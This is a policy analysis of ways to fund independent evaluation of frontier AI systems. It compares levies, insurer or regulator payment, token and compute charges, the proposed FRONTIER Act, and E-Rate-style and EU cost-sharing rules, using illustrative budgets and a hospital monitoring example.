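Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to letting the company pay its own auditor. They recommend none of them, but think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. The second and third columns below are inferences:

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the auditor | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | The insurer | It has little reason to study losses that its policy does not cover |
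| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator | Political pressure on the regulator |
| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work | Those businesses | They seldom have access to the developer's records |
| An industry-wide levy | An industry body or an independent one | An industry body might prefer lenient auditors |

The argument for insurers is that they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but policy limits cap that loss. If a policy pays at most $500 million, an accident that causes $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks could affect the whole world at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurance therefore seems better suited to paying for checks on common, limited failures than on catastrophic ones.

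Businesses that use AI have good reason to want honest evaluations of it, but each would benefit if another business paid for them. If one hospital commissioned an audit of a diagnostic model, every other hospital could read the summary for free. A levy on all hospitals that use the model would solve this problem.

The compulsory fund combines a levy with a pool, and its administrator could be part of a government agency or of a separate institution. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be voluntary and could start without a new law. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

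Their model is the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The example shows that businesses can set up inspections before a government requires them to. However, a factory owner had an obvious interest in keeping his own boiler from exploding, whereas much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people with no connection to its developer.

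None of these three proposals cites E-Rate or a universal service fund as a model. An industry-wide levy is the most similar to these funds, but Brundage and colleagues mention it only in a short list and do not discuss which costs it should cover.

### What Congress has proposed

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its main safety duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

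The draft includes public money for the government's own evaluators. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, estimates that the draft implies roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about nine times the centre's current $11 million. The centre would evaluate AI systems, test how well existing evaluation methods work and develop new tools, so general revenue would pay for some of the work in Kalkar and colleagues' third account. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be harder to afford than processors. Even if Congress passed the draft, it would normally have to provide the money in separate spending laws.

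In July the same two representatives turned one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of developer. A company must meet both thresholds, measured over the previous 36 months, to fall into a tier:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Whom the developer must hire |
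|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | An auditor, every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | An auditor and a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months |

Under the double threshold, a company that spent $12 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years would not need a verification organisation, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a company with more customers.

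The bill would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department and pay charges "sufficient to offset the expenses" of registration. The Supreme Court read "sufficient" as a ceiling in the telecoms case, and the ceiling here would be low. If the register cost $2 million a year and ten developers split that equally, each would pay $200,000. The department could not use the fee to pay evaluators, train them or build tests.

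The bill also does not appear to set aside public money for that work. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no appropriation, although the Commerce Department would have to license the verification organisations and deal with their reports. Unless Congress provided more money, the department would have to pay for this from its existing budget.

Developers would therefore choose and pay their own examiners, a conflict of interest that the bill tries to limit. An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding sources, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. But the organisations would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes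 caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. The government could still revoke a lenient organisation's licence, but fear of lawsuits would not discipline these organisations as it does other professionals.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Without a text, there was no fee or appropriation to assess.

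### Charging for tokens, computing power or shares

A legislature could also raise the money from a general charge on AI activity. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They want it to replace tax revenue that governments could lose if AI takes over people's jobs, but the same charge, at a much lower rate, could support an evaluation fund.

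Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year. A 10% charge on those sales would raise $10 billion, but a $50 million evaluation fund would need a charge of only 0.05%. At that rate, the usual worry that a tax will drive companies abroad or slow innovation is weak, and the cost of collecting the money matters much more.

A token charge would be complicated to collect because models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some tokens belong to hidden reasoning that the user never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge for the average use of that kind of model, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out the first two methods, so every audit would currently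 need the third.

Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of what customers pay for tokens, much like an ordinary sales tax. A fund could avoid counting tokens by charging a percentage of AI revenue, but would still have to decide which revenue came from AI. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt services sold to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption would be a poor fit for an evaluation levy, since an employer's system for screening job applicants may need testing more than a consumer's chatbot does.

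A charge on computing power would be based on the number of calculations a model performs. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit, but object that the revenue would fall as models became more efficient. If a developer produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, it would owe half as much. Their own tax, a percentage of the price, could have the same weakness, because a developer that halved its costs might also halve its price.

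Computing power may be more useful for deciding who pays into an evaluation fund than for deciding how much they pay. The FRONTIER Act uses it this way, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a threshold can go out of date, because developers now get better results by using more computing power after the initial training, including while a model answers questions. The bill's threshold includes later training but not the computing power used to answer questions.

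An equity charge could be a tax on shareholders' gains or a requirement that companies give the fund some of their shares. A company worth $100 billion could contribute $10 million by giving the fund 0.01% of its shares. But a fund that kept the shares would profit when the developer did well, and might lose money after publishing a damaging evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would bar individual evaluators from assessing a company in which they directly hold shares, and it would make little sense to let the fund that pays them hold those shares. The fund could sell the shares immediately, but then charging cash would be simpler for most companies.

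The three bases also differ in how they treat open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy:

| Base | Measuring it | Avoiding it | Open-weight models | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Difficult without access to the model | Run a model on private hardware | Misses copies that users run themselves | Easy to exempt by revenue |
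| Training computation | Fairly easy if the developer rents its processors | Train in another country | Charges the developer once, however many people use the model | Easy to exempt with a threshold |
| Shares | Easy if the company is listed, uncertain if it is private | Move ownership abroad | Misses non-profits and universities | Start-ups may owe money before they have income |

None of these seems better than an invoice based on expected workload, as long as only a handful of developers have to pay. A general charge would become more attractive if the fund also covered thousands of companies that build products on those developers' models, because estimating each company's workload would be expensive.

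### Would the fund depend too much on the companies?

If five developers funded the pool equally, losing one would cut its income by a fifth. The administrator might therefore hesitate to approve work that could put a company out of business, even though no company could legally refuse to pay. Kalkar and colleagues would require reserves, which would help, and the public body that approves the budget could raise the other companies' fees.

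Khan points out that the leading AI companies would keep some influence over evaluations even if the money came from a different source, because they have much of the expertise needed to design tests, and whoever defines a test helps to define what counts as dangerous. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final decision to a public body. A fund that paid only for evaluations would not cover the cost of these safeguards, but the third account could.

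### Would the fee keep new companies out?

Khan calls audit and testing requirements a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to join the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues think a small start-up unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. A flat fee would make this worse, since $2 million is 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million a year but 0.02% for one earning $10 billion.

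The thresholds remove much of this objection. A developer would not need an audit under the FRONTIER Act until it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If audits cost $2 million a year, they would total $6 million over that period, or 0.6% of $1 billion. The objection is much stronger against Kalkar and colleagues' longer-term plan, which would cover some high-risk uses of AI by ordinary companies. The maker of an AI tutor might have only a few million dollars in revenue, so the sliding scale would have to set its fee well below the cost of the work.

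### Would a government evaluator be simpler?

The pooled fund needs a licensing body, an administrator, an allocation committee and an authority to settle disputes, most of which do not exist yet. A network of private assessors makes sense when the government has too much work to do itself, as with FedRAMP, the programme that checks cloud services for federal agencies, but Khan points out that there are only about five leading AI developers. Khan argues that government evaluators could therefore start sooner, would not depend on payment from the companies they assessed and could work more closely with classified information.

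This may be the best objection to the plan, at least for the most advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers each release a model about every two months, so five developers would produce around 30 releases a year. If the $100 million in the June draft were spent only on evaluating these releases, each would get about $3.3 million, enough for a substantial evaluation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a similar proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy.

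A serious weakness of a fixed budget, though, is that it does not grow with the number of models to evaluate. If developers doubled their releases, a government evaluator with the same $100 million would have half as much for each model, while a workload fee would raise more money to hire evaluators. OpenAI has proposed letting developers release a model if the government does not finish evaluating it by a deadline, and Khan notes that this rule would protect the public least when the evaluators were busiest.

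The number of evaluations would also grow quickly if they covered uses of AI as well as models. One model might help screen job applicants, teach fractions and advise patients, and each use could need different experts. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private evaluators may become reasonable as the work grows. Government evaluators could begin with the most advanced models while a fund built up a supply of private evaluators for everything else.

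### Would general revenue be more accountable?

A legislature that pays for evaluation from general revenue has to defend the cost and can question the evaluators about it every year. A fee may get less attention because most voters never see it, as critics of the telecoms levy also complain. Approving the fund's budget in public and publishing its accounts would partly address this. Congress could go further and require the fund to get congressional approval before spending the fees, as India does with its telecoms levy, but the money could then sit unspent.

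Funding the licensing body from general revenue also exposes it to political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may need protection from changes of government, budget restrictions and public-sector pay limits. The pay limits matter particularly because AI companies compete for the same specialists.

The stronger argument for general revenue is that some evaluation work benefits people beyond the companies that pay for it. Schools and foreign governments, for example, could use a good public test of AI tutors, and it is hard to say which developer created the need for it. Kalkar and colleagues accept limited public co-funding, citing the Health Effects Institute, an air-pollution research body funded by both the US government and vehicle makers. A legislature could charge developers for evaluations of their own systems and use tax money for some of the shared methods and training.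 This would also give the methods and training a budget that could not be spent on urgent evaluations.

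## Dividing one AI evaluation budget by each set of rules

If a government applied E-Rate's rules to $100 million of AI evaluation, the companies under evaluation would pay about three-quarters of the bill directly. Under a pooled inspection fee, they would pay a tenth of it directly and the rest through the fund. The budget below is invented. It covers a year of outside evaluation for ten developers of advanced models, two of them small:

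| Line | Cost |
|---|---|
| Model usage and computing | $20 million |
| Evaluators' pay | $35 million |
| Test environments and software | $10 million |
| Training new evaluators | $5 million |
| Secure access | $10 million |
| Monitoring after release | $15 million |
| Public reporting | $5 million |
| Total | $100 million |

Secure access covers protected rooms at the developers' offices and the time their engineers spend answering questions. Any evaluator can use the test environments. Monitoring is a contract with an outside firm. The budget leaves out the cost of running a fund.

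### Four ways to divide the bill

Under the E-Rate rule, a levy on all developers pays part of the cost of a defined core. The computing, model usage, environments and software that the tests run on are the closest equivalent to a school's wiring, and they cost $30 million. With the 80% discount from the earlier school example, the levy pays $24 million. Each developer pays the rest of its core costs and certifies that it has secured everything else the tests need, including the evaluators.

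A developer would have to keep those other costs out of its application. Under the federal rule *47 C.F.R. § 54.504*, as it stood in November 2024, USAC must deny an entire request if 30% or more of it is for ineligible services, and 70% of a request for the whole evaluation would be ineligible.

The EU rule starts from legal duties. Suppose the law requires developers to have their models tested, give evaluators access and monitor the models after release, and this work costs $80 million. Public budgets pay the other $20 million, for shared test environments, training and public reporting. Most developers pay their own costs, because a sector fund compensates only for an unfair burden. If the two small developers have an unfair net cost of $5 million between them, the fund's levy pays that and developers pay the remaining $75 million directly.

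Under the filter rule, a government makes evaluation a condition of something developers want, such as cheap computing power, and pays for none of the evaluation. In principle, the developers owe the full $100 million, but they would probably spend less if nobody checked the evaluations. In practice, the condition might also omit training and public reporting, which help the whole field more than they help any one developer.

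A pooled fee pays for everything except secure access, which only the developers can provide. The main account in Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund would factor in monitoring work, so the fee should cover monitoring.

| Line | E-Rate rule | EU rule | Filter rule | Pooled fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage and computing | Levy 80%, developer 20% | Developer | Developer | Fund |
| Evaluators' pay | Developer | Developer | Developer | Fund |
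| Test environments and software | Levy 80%, developer 20% | Public budget | Developer | Fund |
| Training new evaluators | Developer | Public budget | Developer | Fund |
| Secure access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Monitoring after release | Developer | Developer | Developer | Fund |
| Public reporting | Developer | Public budget | Developer | Fund |

The table leaves out the $5 million that the EU levy gives the small developers. With that included, the totals are:

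| Rule | Levy or pooled fee | Developers directly | Public budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Rate | $24 million | $76 million | $0 |
| EU | $5 million | $75 million | $20 million |
| Filter | $0 | $100 million | $0 |
| Pooled fee | $90 million | $10 million | $0 |

The AI industry pays the full $100 million under three of the four rules. Those three differ mainly in how much of the money each developer controls. Developers pay the evaluators' $35 million directly under the E-Rate and filter rules, but pay evaluators nothing directly under the pooled fee.

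### If computing takes more of the budget

The budget assumes that model usage and computing make up 20% of the cost, but the actual share could be very different. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested six models on a question-and-answer game for $363, less than one day of a researcher's time costs. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can put advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, spent $125,606 on nine models, enough to pay for about five months of an employee who costs $300,000 a year. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a study of how to make automated audits look more like real use, spent about $160,000 on model calls for one set of results.

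Falling prices may not reduce the share. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen sharply, while the overall cost of running benchmarks had stayed the same or risen.

The next table raises the computing share to 45% and then 70%, keeping the total at $100 million and shrinking the other lines in proportion. It holds the EU payment to small developers at $5 million. The figures show what developers pay directly:

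| Rule | Computing at 20% | Computing at 45% | Computing at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Rate | $76.0 million | $58.5 million | $41.0 million |
| EU | $75.0 million | $81.3 million | $87.5 million |
| Filter | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |
| Pooled fee | $10.0 million | $6.9 million | $3.8 million |

The E-Rate result changes most when computing takes a larger share of the budget. Each additional percentage point moves $700,000 from developers' direct payments to the levy. Under the EU rule, the same change moves $250,000 from public budgets to developers, because computing is part of their legal duty and the publicly funded extras shrink. The pooled fee hardly changes because it pays for both people and computing.

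The definition of the core can affect what the levy pays more than the price of computing does. If the E-Rate rule also covered evaluators' pay and monitoring, the core in the original budget would rise from $30 million to $80 million, and the levy would pay $64 million. That is $40 million more than before, compared with the $35 million added by raising computing from 20% to 70%.

This could easily happen with monitoring. E-Rate excludes round-the-clock network monitoring from basic maintenance but allows it in a managed service, so a contract's wording could decide whether the levy paid another $12 million.

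The amount the levy pays also depends on the discount. At the 20% rate that USAC's *Discount Matrix* (2024) gives to urban schools with almost no poor pupils, the levy would pay only $6 million of the original budget. A legislature that borrowed the E-Rate rule should therefore decide which costs are eligible and what discount to apply before it considers forecasts of computing prices.

### What an AI fund could borrow from E-Rate

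E-Rate applicants can find out in advance what the programme will pay for. USAC's *Announcements* (2026) reported that the FCC had released the eligible services list for the 2027 funding year on 10 November, ahead of the application window, which opens in early 2027. An evaluator with a similar list could plan a test without first negotiating whether the fund covered a software licence.

Applicants' prices are public too, with narrow exceptions, and the Code of Federal Regulations bars newer contracts from keeping them secret. The FCC's *Promoting Fair and Open Competitive Bidding in the E-Rate Program* (2026) also requires suppliers to submit their bids through a USAC portal from the 2028 funding year, and schools to upload their contracts and the documents that explain their choice. AI developers and evaluators usually negotiate in private, so a fund that required even basic price information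 would make it much easier to tell whether $1 million was a normal price for an evaluation.

Cost sharing gives a recipient a reason to turn down what it does not need. This is useful when the recipient wants the service, but in AI evaluation it could encourage the wrong savings. In *AutoformBench*, about 62% of the spending went on runs that failed. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000, nearly a quarter of the total. Dropping them would not change the ranking of the nine models, so a developer paying part of the bill might call them wasteful. But in a safety evaluation, a task that no model can do yet may give the first warning when a new model can.

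A capped pilot is easier to defend because early funding requests can far exceed what applicants eventually need, as E-Rate's cybersecurity pilot showed. A $10 million pilot could pay for ten AI evaluations at $1 million each and publish the cost of each budget item. The results would be a better basis for a permanent levy than the percentages used here.

E-Rate also makes applicants consider complementary costs. A school must certify under oath and keep records for ten years, but it does not have to give any figures. An AI fund could require a staffing plan and a budget before paying anything, so that a developer could not get subsidised computing with only two people to check thousands of results.

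### Why the comparison is poor for AI developers

E-Rate subsidises access for schools and libraries that might otherwise go without it. Its rules exclude for-profit schools and schools with endowments above $50 million. A leading AI developer has far more money than that, and evaluation checks a risk that the developer creates.

The levy could also return the developers' own money to them. If the ten developers were the same size and needed the same amount of testing, each would pay $2.4 million into the E-Rate-style levy and get $2.4 million back as a discount. The industry would be paying to administer a fund that changed almost nothing. A levy based on size could still help small developers, but lower fees or an exemption would do that more simply. E-Rate avoids this problem because its money mostly moves from telephone customers to schools and libraries.

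Some of the discount would pay developers for the use of their own models. Suppose half of the $20 million for model usage and computing goes to fees that developers charge for testing their own models. At an 80% discount, the levy would pay $8 million of these fees. A developer whose list price was well above its costs could profit from its own evaluation.

E-Rate partly protects schools from high prices by letting them challenge a carrier's rate if it is above the "lowest corresponding price", roughly the lowest that similar customers pay. This would work less well for an evaluator with unusual needs who is buying access to a model that only one company sells. Requiring developers to let evaluators use their models for free would be simpler.

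Usage fees are also hard to fit into a fund that commits money in advance. Lumen Technologies, a telecoms company, asked the FCC about E-Rate support for network services whose price depends on how much a school uses them. E-Rate's application form records a fixed cost, and in June 2026 the FCC asked how USAC could commit the right amount for a bill that changes every month. It also asked whether such services should stay ineligible. AI model usage is normally priced this way, so the part of an evaluation most like E-Rate's core would be hard to enter on an E-Rate form.

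Defining the core as computing has a more serious problem, because it leaves out the people who decide what to test and what the results mean. It could also push evaluators towards automated work even when people would do it better. Suppose experts can review a set of results for $50,000, while an AI model can do it for $100,000. With an 80% discount on model usage, the developer pays $50,000 for the experts but $20,000 for the AI model. The developer would save $30,000 by choosing the method with the higher full price, even if the model missed something an expert would have noticed.

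Finally, co-payment can weaken an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator still depends on the developer for its next contract. E-Rate's bidding rules could make this worse. They require schools to give price more weight than any other factor, which is sensible when buying a router that meets a stated standard. A developer that chose its evaluator this way would have an official reason to prefer a short, cheap examination.

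Kalkar and colleagues would instead count the quality of an evaluator's past work, so that doing inexpensive work was not enough to win assignments.

These objections apply mainly to the discount, the co-payment and a narrow core. A pooled fund could omit all three and still publish a list of eligible costs, collect prices and begin with a pilot.

### Schools, hospitals and small public bodies

The analogy works better for organisations that use AI systems they did not build. A small hospital that buys an AI tool to flag suspicious X-rays may not employ anyone who can test it, but it still needs to know whether the tool misses fractures in its own patients.

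A test of the tool elsewhere may not answer that question. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and setting that the evaluator examined, because performance can change with the users and how an organisation works. They also note that organisations using AI rarely have access to what the developer knows, and that often nobody collects data on how a system works in practice. Some monitoring therefore has to happen in the hospital.

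Suppose this monitoring costs $110,000 a year and the hospital gets an 80% discount. The figures are invented:

| Cost | Amount | Fund pays if only software is eligible | Fund pays if people are eligible too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software and model usage | $40,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Radiologists' time to check a sample of X-rays | $60,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Staff training | $10,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
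| Total | $110,000 | $32,000 | $88,000 |
| Hospital pays | | $78,000 | $22,000 |

Copying E-Rate exactly would leave the hospital with 71% of the cost. The software could compare the tool's results with earlier ones, but without radiologists the hospital might not know which results were wrong. Subsidizing staff as well as software would raise the cost of supporting 1,000 such hospitals from $32 million to $88 million a year. The cheaper subsidy, though, could pay for a lot of software that hospitals don't have the staff time to use.

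The hospital's share threatens independence less than a developer's would, because the hospital treats the patients and has good reason to want faults found. The managers who chose the tool may not welcome bad news, though. Paying $22,000 also gives the hospital some reason to refuse monitoring it does not need. If AI developers and vendors paid the levy, the money would go to other organisations.

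E-Rate's discount scale would also be useful here if the fund based discounts on each hospital's share of low-income patients. Small hospitals could hire an evaluator together, much as schools apply to E-Rate in consortia. In April 2026 the FCC barred private companies from joining those consortia, partly to keep schools and libraries in control of the bidding. A similar rule would stop an AI vendor from helping choose the firm that monitors its product.

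The list of eligible costs would have to depend on how an organisation uses a system. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need independent verification. A city government could then get help to monitor its hiring system but not its email assistant. Some software would serve both purposes, and E-Rate has a practical rule for such mixed use. Since 2023, the FCC has presumed that a school need not separate out the cost of ineligible internet use if at least 90% of its use is eligible.

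A public body could avoid needing a subsidy by making the vendor include monitoring in the price. This would be simpler, and a large hospital group might be able to insist on it. But a small school district has much less bargaining power, and a vendor that monitored its own product would have a reason to play down its faults. A fund could pay for outside checks for small buyers, while larger buyers negotiated their own.

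Money alone would not get an evaluator the information it needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the algorithm it used. The agency failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely data, which hampered their audits. A subsidy for monitoring software would not have gotten the auditors that data.

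Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share information with the evaluators of systems that other organisations use. The EU's AI Act already makes providers of general-purpose models share some information with companies that build those models into their own products. A hospital that buys the finished product is one step further from the developer, so its evaluator may need a separate legal right to the developer's information.
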